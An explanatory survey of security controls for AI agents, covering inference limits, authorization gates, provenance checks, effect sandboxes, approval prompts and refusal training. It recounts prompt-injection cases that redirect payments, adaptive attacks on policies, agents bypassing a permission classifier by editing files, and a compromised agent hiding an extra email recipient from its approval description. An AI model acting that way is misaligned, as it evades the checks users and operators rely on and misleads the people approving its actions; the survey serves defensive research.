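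Adding random noise to the answers avoids many of these refusals. The standard approach is differential privacy, which Microsoft's *Database Privacy* describes as making a system behave in essentially the same way with or without any one person's data. Formally, a randomized system *M* is ε-differentially private if, for any two databases *D* and *D*′ that differ in one person's record and any set of outputs *A*:

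Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *A*] ≤ e^ε × Pr[*M*(*D*′) ∈ *A*]

A smaller ε means stronger privacy and more noise. Enough noise to hide Dana's salary would make a total for five people useless but would hardly affect a total for 50,000. The privacy loss adds up, so *n* answers that each satisfy the definition with ε together satisfy it only with *n*ε. Lahjouji and Colaco regard tracking the total loss across an agent's whole session as an open problem.

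Adding noise to query answers offers little protection unless the number of answers is limited. *Linear Program Reconstruction in Practice* (2018) reports a simulation in which 1,150 noisy counts were enough to reconstruct a database of 100 entries with more than 95% accuracy. An agent that writes and runs code could easily issue that many queries.

Repetition also weakens other disguises. In *Fresh Keys, Stale Secrets*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) simulated small firms that disguise their prices and costs before asking a cloud model for advice. One method replaces the numbers but keeps their order. From a single prompt, the model's provider could estimate 25.0% of the firms' profit margins to within five percentage points, which is little better than guessing from industry statistics. After 16 prompts about the same numbers, each with a fresh disguise, the share rose to 59.4%. Reusing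 one disguise would have been safer, because each fresh one gave the provider another independent view of the same numbers.

Another approach is to assume the model will draw the conclusion and limit where that conclusion can go. The harness could have the assistant enter expenses in a form with fields only for the date, amount, restaurant and guest, which leaves no room for a remark about a job search. This is less practical for tasks that need free text, because a filter would have to recognize a sensitive conclusion without knowing what to look for. The judges in TOP-Bench had it easier, since they received the conclusion along with the answer. The harness would also have to keep the model's reasoning from the recipient, because in 11% of the runs with reasoning, the conclusion appeared only there.

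Training the model to be discreet requires no forms or filters and only slightly reduces the number of tasks it completes, but it does not guarantee discretion. After TOP-Align, Qwen3-32B still leaked the conclusion in almost two-thirds of cases. The training also targets what the model writes in its answer, so the model may still draw the conclusion and act on it.

### What hiding can still promise

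Sterling's observation confinement holds however well the model reasons, but it covers only states that look the same to the agent. If Dana's salary changes and the other four stay the same, the total for all five changes too. The two states therefore look different to an agent that can read the totals, so hiding Dana's salary record from it isn't enough to keep the salary secret.

There is also a limit to what any model can infer. Let *V* be everything it can read together with everything it knows from training. Its chance of guessing a secret *S* correctly is at most the probability of the likeliest value:

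maxₛ P(*S* = *s* | *V*)

A better reasoner can get closer to this limit but cannot exceed it. For a random 128-bit key, the limit is 1 in 2¹²⁸ as long as nothing in *V* depends on the key. For Dana's salary, the limit is fairly low when the agent has only the total for all five salaries, and rises to 1 when it also has the total for the other four.

Hiding randomly generated keys and passwords from a model therefore works well, even if the model is very capable. Salaries, illnesses and job searches leave traces in other data, and a model's failure to connect those traces today is poor evidence that its successor will fail too. If such a fact must not reach a particular person, the designer should assume the model will work it out, and should control what the agent can send to that person.

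## How do checks on each action work?

To control what an agent can send to a particular person, the harness has to check each message and its recipient before the message goes out. Exposing a tool to an agent doesn't authorize every call the agent makes with it. If an agent has a refund tool, each refund still requires a decision about whether that amount may go to that account. The tool's schema, which specifies the form of its arguments, can't settle that. It can reject an amount written in words, but it can't tell an attacker's account number from a customer's because both have the same form.

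In *Agent Safety is a Box*, Brooker, an engineer at Amazon Web Services, argues that a deterministic layer outside the agent should make this decision. His example is a policy that limits each refund to the original purchase price and each order to one refund. If the layer enforces both rules, a company can work out the most it could lose to false refunds without studying the latest injection attacks. The article's sample rule is simpler and allows one named user to issue refunds below 500. Checking that rule requires only the user's identity and the amount in the call. The other two rules also require the order's price and refund history, which the check has to get from somewhere the model cannot alter.

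### What common frameworks check by default

Developers often build agents on a framework that supplies the loop and the code for running tools. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) audited the public source code of LangChain, its companion LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which connects agents to a payment service, in June 2026. All of them let the developer limit which tools the model can use, but by default none checks the values in each call against a policy and blocks calls that fail.

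LangChain looks up the requested tool by name, usually checks the form of the arguments and then runs the tool. A developer can add a human approval step, but there is none by default. LlamaIndex also checks that the tool exists and then passes it the model's arguments. The Stripe toolkit has a list of permitted actions and works with a restricted key, but within those limits it forwards whatever amount, customer or redirect address the model supplies.

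Mellafe Zuvic demonstrated the gap with a mock merchant system in which a LangChain tool could change the account that receives payouts. A scripted model output requested a change to an attacker's account, and LangChain made the change. LlamaIndex had the same gap in a companion test. Because the model output was scripted, the test doesn't show how often models make bad requests, which a 27-model comparison published with the audit examines.

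The audit did not test any live service, and Stripe's remote servers may have further checks. Mellafe Zuvic describes the results as design choices that leave authorization to the developer, not as vulnerabilities. The results matter most to developers who assume that a short list of tools and a valid schema are enough.

### ScopeGate's decision

Mellafe Zuvic also built ScopeGate, a small program that sits between the model and its tools and applies a policy written by the operator. No language model takes part in the decision. Suppose a hostile email has led an agent to request a payment to account acct_ATTACKER_999, and the operator has verified only acct_MERCHANT_001. ScopeGate goes through the following stages in order and stops at the first failure:

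1. **Scope.** The policy must list the tool. It lists the payment tool, so the call continues. A misspelled or unknown tool name would fail here.
2. **Allowed values.** Every restricted argument must match an entry on its list. The attacker's account does not, so ScopeGate denies the call and the tool never runs.
3. **Money ceiling.** Had the account been a verified one, the amount would have to be a finite number between zero and the tool's limit.
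4. **Protection against repeats.** Where the policy requires it, the call needs an idempotency key, an identifier that lets a payment service recognize a duplicate request. The key must come from the trusted application.
5. **Default denial.** ScopeGate allows only calls that have passed every stage, and it treats any error along the way as a denial.

The fourth stage checks only that a key is present, so the payment service still has to reject duplicates.

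In tests, ScopeGate allowed none of 48 fixed attempts to get around it, including attempts that used invisible characters in account names, look-alike letters, altered tool names and arguments of the wrong type. Mellafe Zuvic then had a language model, GLM-5.2, attack ScopeGate for 40 rounds and told the model the reason for each denial. ScopeGate denied all 29 of the model's unauthorized requests. The other rounds produced nine malformed requests and two harmless ones. ScopeGate made no false denials in 10 separate benign cases.

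The fixed tests had exposed a bug in an earlier version, which used a greater-than comparison to catch amounts that were too large. Many programming languages have a special value called NaN, for "not a number," which can result from an invalid calculation. NaN passed the check because any greater-than or less-than comparison with it is false. The corrected version requires the amount *a* to be finite and to satisfy 0 ≤ *a* ≤ ceiling, which NaN cannot do. It is safer to define a valid amount than to list the reasons for rejecting one.

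A persuasive attacker can do very little against an exact match with a list, so these tests mainly look for programming errors of this kind. Mellafe Zuvic wrote both the gate and the fixed tests, and other testers might find errors that they missed. The evidence on false denials is even weaker. A gate that wrongly denied one in ten legitimate calls would make no mistakes on 10 benign cases about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰).

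### Where the policy comes from

A hostile email can change which account the model asks to pay, but not the operator's list of verified accounts. If the model could add accounts to the list, the email could change the list too. Mellafe Zuvic therefore excludes from the policy anything that comes from a model's output, even indirectly. A list of suppliers that a model compiled from last month's invoices would break this rule, because an attacker could have sent one of the invoices.

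The facts a policy relies on need the same protection. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) describes a shop's agent that reads an injected instruction to charge the cost of an exchange to an attacker's gift card. The policy requires the customer's confirmation, and the model cannot meet this requirement by saying that the customer agreed. LeanGuard accepts only a confirmation that the customer gives on a trusted screen for that exact exchange, and each confirmation works once. It also checks the shop's records, which show that the gift card is not on the customer's account.

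LeanGuard has three kinds of rules. A permit makes a class of calls possible, a requirement adds a condition and a forbid rules a call out:

allow ⇔ (at least one permit holds) ∧ (every requirement holds) ∧ (no forbid holds) ∧ (no rule produced an error)

The rules can refer to earlier events. For example, a rule can let an agent change an order only once, and only after reading it. LeanGuard records an approved call before the tool runs, so the agent cannot repeat a single-use action while the outcome of the first attempt is still unknown. Brooker's limit of one refund per order needs this kind of record.

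Sankar and colleagues wrote LeanGuard in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs, and proved that its decisions match the formal meaning of the policy. The proof cannot show that the policy is the right one. Covering 43 customer-service tools in a benchmark called τ²-bench took 45 rules and 583 lines of Lean. An automated aid drafted the rules from written instructions, and people reviewed and corrected them. Amazon's service similarly converts plain-language policies into formal rules. Having a model write the draft would break Mellafe Zuvic's rule, but it is less risky than having a model write policy while reading strangers' email. The drafting model reads the operator's own text, so the main danger is a mistake that the reviewer misses.

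LeanGuard's effect on task success in tests depended heavily on the policy it enforced. On τ²-bench, five Qwen models without a guard made at least 33 calls that the policy forbade. With LeanGuard they made none, and when each denial included the violated rule and a hint, task success was 70.9%, compared with 72.7% without LeanGuard. On DTap, a benchmark of prompt injection, the success rate of attacks in the user's own message fell from 57.9% to 5.9%, and that of attacks in outside content fell from 22.3% to 3.8%. But success on ordinary tasks also fell, from 53.1% to 12.5%, because the policy in this test let the agent read data but not change anything, and many of the tasks require a change. Success did not fall in telecom, where the tasks need only reading.

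### Rules that a model writes

Fixed rules suit a refund agent that does the same job every day. A general assistant may need to email a colleague in one task and pay a bill in the next, so nobody can write a narrow policy for every request in advance. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) has a language model write the policy for each task. Ordinary code then checks every call against that policy and blocks any that no rule allows.

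In an example of how Progent works, a user asks an agent to carry out the tasks in an email from Alice. The first policy allows only a search for that email. In the email, Alice asks for a summary of recent messages to be posted to the user's Slack account, so the policy model proposes adding tools for reading mail and posting to Slack. When the agent learns that the account name is "alice," the policy model narrows the posting rule to that name. One of the recent messages contains an instruction to forward the inbox to an outside address. No rule allows the agent to send email, so Progent blocks the forward.

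The policy model has to read untrusted text to make these updates, which means an attacker can try to influence it. Shi and colleagues address this by treating additions and restrictions differently. If *A*(*P*) is the set of calls that policy *P* allows, a new policy *P*′ takes effect automatically only when:

*A*(*P*′) ⊆ *A*(*P*)

A solver, a program that settles logical questions of this kind, checks whether the condition holds. If *P*′ would allow even one new call, it needs approval from a person or a predefined rule. The permissions can therefore never grow without approval, whatever the policy model has read.

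With GPT-4o, Progent reduced attack success on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0%, and Shi and colleagues report that the agent remained about as useful. They approved every expansion automatically to imitate a careless user, which meant the solver's verdict had no effect. The 1.0% therefore reflects how well GPT-4o writes policies more than it reflects the guarantee. The first policy alone, which the model writes before it reads any hostile text, reduced attack success to 2.5%. When a careful person reviewed the first policy and every expansion, attack success was 0%. Only 6% of updates were expansions, so the reviewer would have had few updates to check.

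Narisetty and colleagues repeated the test independently with a much weaker model, Qwen2.5-7B, which both acted as the agent and wrote the policies. They used eight user tasks from each of three AgentDojo workplaces, paired them with every attacker goal, and ran the whole study three times. They also wrote an adaptive attack, which presents the harmful action as a routine, already authorized step so that the policy model will permit it. In the table, task success is the share of cases under the standard attack in which the agent still completed the user's task. All figures are percentages.

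| Workplace | Attack success: no defense | Progent | Progent, adaptive attack | Task success: no defense | Progent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0 | 1.9 | 3.7 | 31.9 | 31.9 |
| Slack | 58.3 | 10.8 | 4.2 | 47.5 | 20.8 |
| Workspace | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 56.3 | 28.5 |
| Average | 25.8 | 4.2 | 2.6 | 45.2 | 27.1 |

The defense worked, but the agent completed far fewer tasks and needed about 15 times as many model calls. Progent halved task success in the Workspace tasks, where it had no successful attacks to prevent because the small model did not follow the injected instructions even without a defense.

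The rerun cannot show that Progent withstands a determined attacker. Narisetty and colleagues tried only one adaptive wording, and it may have failed because the milder phrasing also made the agent less likely to obey. They did not test attacks that were optimized with access to the model's internals or that use only the calls a policy already allows. The drop in task success is also hard to interpret, because a 7-billion-parameter model may write poor policies.

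Other tests fill some of these gaps. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to rewrite injections repeatedly, guided only by whether each one had worked. With GPT-4o-mini as the agent, five defenses had kept the success rate of the standard attacks near zero, but only Progent also held up against the rewritten ones. However, *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) found that Progent's usefulness dropped sharply on tasks that need more tools and more replanning. AgentDyn offers the agent an average of 33 tools per task, compared with about 20 in AgentDojo, and the larger number makes an accurate policy harder to write. Only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 user tasks require the agent to change its plan, so results on that benchmark miss much of the problem.

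### Checks on where an argument came from

ScopeGate needs a list of approved recipients, and Progent needs a model to predict them. A system can instead check where the recipient in a particular call came from, as CaMeL also does. A payment to a new account can then go ahead if the user typed its number.

*AgentCap* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026) applies this idea to the arguments that matter most, such as the recipient of a bank transfer. The operator marks each source of data as trusted or untrusted, and the software records which values the agent received from each. If only untrusted sources support one of these arguments, the software rejects it. FIDES restricts later actions once untrusted text has entered the context, but AgentCap can still allow a payment after the agent has read a hostile email, as long as the recipient also appears in a trusted source.

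An approved call receives a signed token, which a separate gateway checks before the tool runs. In the banking policy, the token for sending money lasts 30 seconds and works once. The agent must already have permission to check the balance and must declare an approved purpose, such as paying a bill. The model supplies that declaration, so it is not evidence of good intentions.

On AgentDojo, AgentCap cut the attack success rate from 45.63% to 5.09% with GPT-4o and from 33.23% to zero with GPT-5.4. Without attacks, it lowered the share of tasks completed by 3.1 and 7.2 percentage points, respectively. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao also tested Progent with GPT-4o. Without attacks, Progent completed 68.04% of the tasks, compared with 78.35% for AgentCap, because the rules generated by its policy model often failed to cover legitimate arguments and so blocked them. This result casts some doubt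 on the claim that Progent barely reduces usefulness, but it comes from the designers of a competing system.

The attacks that still worked with GPT-4o either aimed only to change the agent's text, used an argument that the policy did not protect, or arrived through a field that nobody had labeled. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao wrote their policies from the tools and the descriptions of the user tasks, and froze them before testing. An operator who doesn't know what users will ask for would probably leave more gaps. Like FIDES, the provenance check has trouble with paying an invoice that has just arrived, because the account number appears only in the invoice.

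Provenance alone can be a very blunt test. *PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) combines it with a check of authority. The software converts the user's authenticated request into limits on the task's purpose, resources, arguments and budget, and nothing the model writes can widen them. One part of PACE looks for paths by which untrusted or secret data could lead to an unsafe action. Another compares the effects of the call with those limits. The researchers tested these parts separately on a sample of cases with Qwen-3.8-27B. All figures are percentages.

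| Checks in use | AgentDojo: attack success | AgentDojo: task success | AgentDyn: attack success | AgentDyn: task success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.4 | 76.8 | 25.0 | 66.7 |
| Provenance paths only | 0.0 | 13.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| User's authority only | 0.0 | 64.6 | 1.7 | 36.7 |
| Complete system | 0.0 | 67.2 | 0.0 | 33.3 |

The provenance check stopped the attacks by blocking nearly every action, since a useful agent's actions usually depend on something it has read. The authority check did almost as well against attacks and let far more of the agent's work proceed. The complete system can therefore restore a call the provenance check blocked if the authority check approves it. A restored call may lose the guarantee that no untrusted path leads to the action. Li and colleagues proved that guarantee for a stricter version of PACE that they did not test.

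The version they did test had the lowest attack success in 62 of 79 comparisons with other defenses and tied for the lowest in another 14. An adaptive search succeeded on none of 30 targets with PACE, compared with 21 without a defense. Across the full benchmarks, PACE reduced task success by at most three percentage points, so the halving on AgentDyn in the table may partly reflect the choice of cases.

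Checking provenance can also limit what an agent discloses when there is no attacker. Fu and Fu (2026), in *ArguShield*, consider an agent that books a hotel and fills in the user's passport number and home address because the form has fields for them. ArguShield checks where each value came from, whether the task needs it, and whether the recipient should have it. It then sends the value, holds it until the user confirms, or removes it. Across four models, the rate at which agents disclosed unauthorized information without asking fell from 84% to 9% on standard tasks and from 76% to 6% on high-risk ones. Task success stayed at about 97%, assuming the user approves every request needed to finish the task. A privacy instruction in the prompt reduced disclosure further, but task success fell to about 75% on standard tasks and 69% on high-risk ones.

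An account number is easier to trace than a secret that the model has paraphrased. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026) presents FlowSeal, a defense for private records that therefore keeps one language model in its check. Software labels each record with its owner and intercepts every attempt to write or share data, whether or not the agent recognizes a privacy risk. When necessary, a separate model compares the protected records with the proposed output. This model does not see the agent's conversation, so the attacker cannot argue with it directly. In one attack, an outsider invites the agent to fill in its part of a shared document, and the agent treats the disclosure as ordinary teamwork. FlowSeal reduced leaks under this attack from 52.2% to 0.5%. With FlowSeal, the agent completed 72.4% of benign tasks, compared with 75.9% with the best of the other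 defenses. The interception is deterministic, but a model still judges whether a paraphrase reveals a secret.

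## How are action policies evaded?

An attacker can get past a check on actions without breaking it, because the check decides from only part of what is going on. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Cordon*, state the problem formally. Let *H* be everything that has happened in a task so far, and let π(*H*) be the part of it that the check can read. Suppose that allowing the next action would cause harm after *H* but not after another history, *H*′. If

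π(*H*) = π(*H*′)

then the check cannot reliably tell the two cases apart. A fixed rule has to allow both or deny both.

This matters little for a payment to an approved supplier, where the call specifies the account and the amount, but calls to many of the tools that make agents useful are less explicit.

### When a call does not determine its effect

A command line is the hardest case for an action policy because this one tool can do almost anything the computer can. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks a coding agent to remove old build files and compile a project again. The agent proposes the routine commands "make clean && make." A file in the project determines what "clean" deletes, so the same command deletes only the build folder in one project but the source code and its whole history in another.

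Wu and colleagues built a test around this problem with 102 dangerous tasks. In each, the user asks the agent to run a tool that also deletes or overwrites a file the user needs. Each task has a safe version with the same request and command but harmless code inside the tool. With no approval step, 71.6% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm. With Claude Code's auto mode, in which a language model reviews commands by reading the conversation, 62.7% still did.

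Their remedy, CAPER, judges a command by its effects instead of its text. The harness saves a snapshot of the workspace, runs the command in a sandbox with no network access, and records the files it changed, the credentials it read and the connections it attempted. A second language model compares this record with the user's request. If the model approves, the harness keeps the result. Otherwise, it restores the snapshot and tells the agent why. The table shows how much the record contributes, with all figures in percentages.

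| What the approving model receives | Dangerous tasks ending in harm | Safe twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| The conversation and the command | 17.6 | 61.8 |
| The same, with a model's prediction of the effects | 3.9 | 61.8 |
| The same, with the observed effects | 7.8 | 1.0 |

Without the record, the approving model prevented harm mainly by treating every tool as dangerous. With predicted effects, it prevented slightly more harm than with observed effects, but it still blocked most of the dangerous tools' harmless counterparts. It could tell dangerous tools from harmless ones only when it was given the observed effects.

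The sandbox used for trial runs has no network because restoring a snapshot cannot recall a message that has already left the computer. A malicious program might detect the sandbox and do no harm until later, or spread its damage over several commands that each look harmless. Wu and colleagues did not test against these tactics. A language model also makes CAPER's final decision, so CAPER lacks the small, verifiable check that Anderson's reference monitor requires.

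Adam, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents*, keep language models out of the decision. They note that a tool's description may leave out some of its effects. In their example, a tool described as only writing text to a file also sends usage statistics over the network. Their prototype analyzes the tool's code before anyone uses it and lists every kind of effect the code could have, such as writing a file or opening a connection. A policy can then reject the tool outright when the user is working on confidential code.

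However, the code analysis cannot determine which file a call will write, because the path arrives only with the call. So the tool's developer also wraps each effect in a small sandbox, which compares the actual path or address with a policy that the user's software sends with the call. The analysis confirms that the developer has wrapped every effect and that nothing in the tool alters the policy on its way to the sandbox.

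Adam and colleagues compared four arrangements in three coding scenarios. Each scenario had one version with only the effects the user intended and another with a harmful effect.

| Protection | Intended versions allowed | Harmful versions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| One fixed sandbox around all the tools | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Code analysis alone | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Code analysis with a small sandbox around each effect | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

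In one scenario, the user wanted the agent to add instructions to a settings file in the home directory. The fixed sandbox blocked the write because writing there is usually suspicious. Code analysis alone also blocked it because it could not rule out a write to another file. Combining the two allowed the write because the policy for that request named the file.

Three scenarios replayed from recorded sessions are very little evidence, and the researchers supplied the right policy for each request. The results show that the combination can enforce a good policy, not that a good policy will be available. The prototype also covers only tools written in Rust, and developers must be willing to rewrite them. Web browsing remains difficult because the prototype limits network access by domain. An agent can read and publish posts on the same social media site, and a domain rule can't allow one while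 blocking the other.

As with hidden tools, the agent may produce a blocked effect in another way. Tallam cites an evaluation of Claude Code's permission classifier in which 36.8% of the actions that changed something never reached the classifier, because the agent made the change by editing a file. This can happen without an attacker. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) quotes a software developer who refused several permission requests, watched the agent continue another way, and could not tell whether it was still respecting the boundary.

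### When every step is allowed but the sequence is not

Suppose a user asks an agent to reconcile invoices and send only the totals to the company's outside auditor. A hostile note in one invoice leads the agent to copy the raw invoice lines into report.csv. The agent then asks to send report.csv to the auditor. The tool, the recipient and the file name are all acceptable. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to show that the violation lies in the relation between the attachment, its source data and the user's original restriction.

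The same thing happens without an attacker. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) describes a calendar agent that is allowed to list and change events and send email. A user adds a medical appointment that clashes with a work meeting. The agent moves the meeting, then emails the user's colleagues to explain why and mentions the medical appointment. Permitted facts can combine in the same way inside the model's reasoning, but here the sequence of actions causes the harm.

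In *Semantic Intent Fragmentation*, Ahad, Hossain and colleagues (2026) tested whether a single ordinary-sounding request can lead a model to plan a series of harmless-looking steps that together break policy. In one of their business scenarios, an employee asks for a live feed of customer accounts to an online dashboard so that board members can follow the figures on their own devices. A planning model divides the job into three steps: extracting the records, reformatting them, and publishing them with automatic updates. Each step is routine, but together they put personal data on an outside service without the approval that company policy requires. Ahad and colleagues report that 10 of 14 such requests (71%) led to a plan that broke policy although every step passed the safety classifiers.

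The details weaken this result considerably. The steps fully evaded only four families of classifier, not the six claimed in the paper's summary. A fifth flagged 16 of the 42 steps, along with 7 of 24 harmless ones, and the sixth flagged 11 of the 14 plans and all eight harmless plans. Both flagged too many harmless cases to be useful, but they did not miss the attacks. In one of the ten successes, the harm was visible in a single step. A language model asked to look for violations in individual steps found one in each of the 14 scenarios. The classifiers therefore failed partly because they look for things like toxic language and have no information about company policy. That undercuts the paper's claim that no improvement to single-step checks could close the gap. The researchers also simulated the agents with fairly small models instead of testing a working business system.

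Ahad and colleagues propose a language model that reviews the whole plan before any step runs. They report that it caught all ten attacks when combined with rules about data flow, but a plan counted as a successful attack only if this same reviewer had labeled it unsafe, so the reviewer could not have missed one. Its approval of all eight harmless plans is more informative, though eight is a small number.

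Hossain and colleagues provide firmer evidence that a check needs a record of the agent's earlier steps. Their monitor records which files and data each new file came from, and blocks an action if its sources conflict with the user's restriction. With Llama-3.1-8B as the agent, the monitor reduced attack runs that ended in an unauthorized effect from 52 to 6 out of 120, while completed harmless tasks fell only from 104 to 100 out of 120. In a separate test, the full monitor detected 69 of 80 violations that depended on earlier steps. It detected 48 without the links between files, and 16 without any memory of earlier steps. The monitor depends on complete records. When some were missing and it blocked whatever it could not trace, the agent finished only 76.7% of the harmless tasks.

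Checking the history can come too late if the agent does something irreversible before the violation becomes clear. Chen and colleagues' system, Cordon, therefore holds effects back until it can review the whole task. In their example, an agent investigating an outage reads a log that happens to contain a secret key, summarizes the log, writes a note on how to fix the fault and prepares a Slack message to the team.

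1. Cordon makes any changes to files in a shadow copy. The agent can read its own changes, but nobody else can.
2. It puts the Slack message in an outbox instead of sending it.
3. As the agent works, Cordon records that the summary came from the log and that the message came from the summary.
4. Before anything takes effect, Cordon checks the whole chain against the policy. Since the chain leads from a secret to a channel that isn't authorized to receive it, Cordon cancels the message and discards the shadow copy. Had the chain been acceptable, it would have saved the files and released the message.

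Chen and colleagues tested Cordon and versions of existing defenses on 45 workflows that each led to a harmful effect when the agent ran unprotected. The existing defenses stopped 14 of them in time, detected 5 too late and missed 26. Cordon stopped all 45. When a policy approved every risky effect, the average task took 31.4 seconds instead of 25.6, including the wait for approval. On two sets of ordinary tasks, the agent did about as well with Cordon as without it.

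Cordon's perfect score is less impressive than it looks because the researchers designed the workflows around the same kinds of violation that its rules cover, and they adapted the rival defenses themselves. Cordon cannot contain a tool whose side effects it cannot observe, or take back a message it has released. Some effects also cannot wait until the end of the task. An agent that negotiates a meeting time by email needs each reply before it can continue, so Cordon has to check each message using only the evidence available at that point. Holding effects back works best when the agent can do most of its work privately and act on the outside world once, at the end.

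### When a stranger's text has to direct the action

A user may ask an agent to read an email and, if it is a meeting request, add the meeting to the calendar. The email's author decides whether the agent acts, and when and where the meeting takes place. A rule that untrusted text may never direct an action would block the task. Narisetty and colleagues call tasks like this the deepest open problem for defenses that check actions, because nobody has a principled account of which of these tasks can be made safe.

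The usual answer is endorsement, in which the user confirms the action before it happens. This moves the decision to someone who knows what they wanted, but people who see many such requests stop reading them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of those commands are probably safe, so the figure alone is little evidence that users aren't reading the prompts. Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

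The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a real user would. Anthropic also had an interest in the outcome, since it was arguing for auto mode, which blocked 89% of the same commands. But independent evidence supports the finding. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 user reports and found 80 in which approval had become automatic, sometimes because users had switched off the prompts to avoid answering hundreds per session. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the user's files.

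Better approval prompts help. Hossain and colleagues asked 80 volunteers to each approve or refuse 12 actions, half of them unsafe, using one of four displays.

| What the reviewer sees | Unsafe actions approved | Legitimate actions approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact arguments as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
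| The user's restriction and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

The last display includes a statement such as "The attachment was built from raw invoice rows," with links to the steps that support it. Most of the improvement came from giving people the facts, and the further gain from arranging them is uncertain because the margin of error includes no difference. Even with the best display, people approved nearly a quarter of the unsafe actions, and they probably paid more attention than they would at work, where almost every request is harmless. Good decisions also took about twice as long, which is hard to sustain over hundreds of prompts.

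Endorsement has a second weakness when the agent writes the approval request. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to email a report to their boss. A compromised agent adds a hidden copy to an outside address and leaves this out of its description. The researchers tested 15 language models as approvers. All of them approved the email when they read the agent's description, and all refused it when separate software generated the description from the actual call. The researchers did not test people, who might read the second version less carefully. They also found that the action could be changed after approval in four of the eight agent frameworks where they could measure this. The approval therefore has to be tied to the exact call, so that any change invalidates it.

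Another way to reduce fatigue is to ask less often. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes systems that have the user approve a plan instead of every step. Anthropic found that users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of single requests, which suggests they read plans more carefully. A plan works less well for the meeting request, because the agent would have to write it before reading the email. The user could limit the damage to one false event by approving "add one event to my calendar" in advance, but someone would still have to check the details to know whether the meeting is real. Doshi and colleagues suggest asking for confirmation only when an action is ambiguous or the stakes are high, and letting fixed rules allow or block the rest.

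### Why tighter rules cost usefulness

The fixed rules then have to be right. Suppose a company lets an agent pay invoices that arrive by email. In a typical month it receives 100 genuine ones:

- 70 from known suppliers for $1,000 or less, of which 50 match an unpaid purchase order
- 20 from known suppliers for more than $1,000
- 10 from new suppliers for $1,000 or less

It also receives five false invoices for $900 each, which name accounts it has never paid, and a known supplier accidentally bills it twice for $600. The company tries three rules in turn.

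| The agent may pay | Genuine invoices paid | Wrong invoices paid | Money lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any account, up to $1,000 per invoice | 80 | 6 | $5,100 |
| Known accounts, up to $1,000 per invoice | 70 | 1 | $600 |
| Known accounts, up to $1,000, with a matching unpaid order | 50 | 0 | $0 |

The first rule is too loose because it limits each payment but not the total. An attacker who wants more money can send more invoices. Kodathala and colleagues list splitting an amount to stay under a threshold as an attack on approval systems. A monthly limit would cap the loss, but once false invoices had used it up, the agent would refuse genuine ones too. The third rule is too strict because a person still has to pay half of the genuine invoices.

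The second rule blocks the five false invoices, but also ten genuine ones from new suppliers. It can't separate them because it checks only the account and the amount, and both kinds name an unknown account and an amount under $1,000. In Chen and colleagues' terms, π is the same for both. Moving the threshold or shortening the list of accounts only changes how many invoices of both kinds go through.

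To do better on both counts, the rule needs another fact that differs between the two kinds of invoice. For example, someone in purchasing could confirm each new supplier by telephone and record the account number where the agent cannot change it. The agent could then pay the ten new suppliers and still refuse the false invoices. Extra facts also helped in the earlier tests. CAPER used observed effects to reduce both the harm and the number of safe commands it blocked. When Hossain and colleagues removed the user's stated restriction from their monitor, it detected fewer violations and raised three times as many false alarms. But someone has to collect each such fact and protect it from the attacker, and this work grows with the number of tasks.

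People often write broad rules to save work. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some commands run without an approval prompt. Many of these rules allow any command that starts the Python interpreter, which allows nearly everything, because the agent can write any program and have Python run it. Claude Code's auto mode now ignores such rules. A language model can write narrower rules for each task, as in Progent, but hostile text may then mislead the model into allowing too much.

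Doshi and colleagues adapt a method from aviation safety to find missing rules before an accident happens. The designer lists everyone the agent affects, what each person values and how they could lose it, then works back to the actions that could cause the loss. With a calendar agent, for example, the user values privacy and the other guests value prompt notice. The resulting rules are that no email may contain event details that should be kept private from its recipient, and that every change to an event must be followed by an email to each guest. The researchers wrote a formal model of the agent and had software search every sequence of steps up to a fixed length. The software quickly found leaks without the rules but none with them, and the agent could still reschedule a meeting and notify the guests while following the rules.

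The search covers only the tools and dangers that the designers put into the model, and it relies on correct labels for private data. It was feasible because the calendar agent has three tools and one job. Doshi and colleagues therefore recommend narrow agents, since it is hard to state precise safety requirements for an assistant that might do anything.

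## How far can trained refusals be relied on?

An assistant that can do almost anything will get requests that no rule covers, and its response to them depends on how its developer trained it. Training has to teach the model to refuse when its own user asks for help with fraud or violence, even if the user tries to talk it out of refusing (a jailbreak). Training also has to teach it to ignore instructions from people who are not its user, which is the defense against prompt injection, and a model can be good at one of these and poor at the other.

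### How developers train these habits

To train refusals, developers collect harmful requests, pair them with suitable answers, and adjust the model's weights to make those answers more likely. They then usually have people or another model compare pairs of answers, and train the model toward the better one. Both stages change the probabilities of what the model writes rather than installing a rule, and only testing can show how well the change carries over to new requests.

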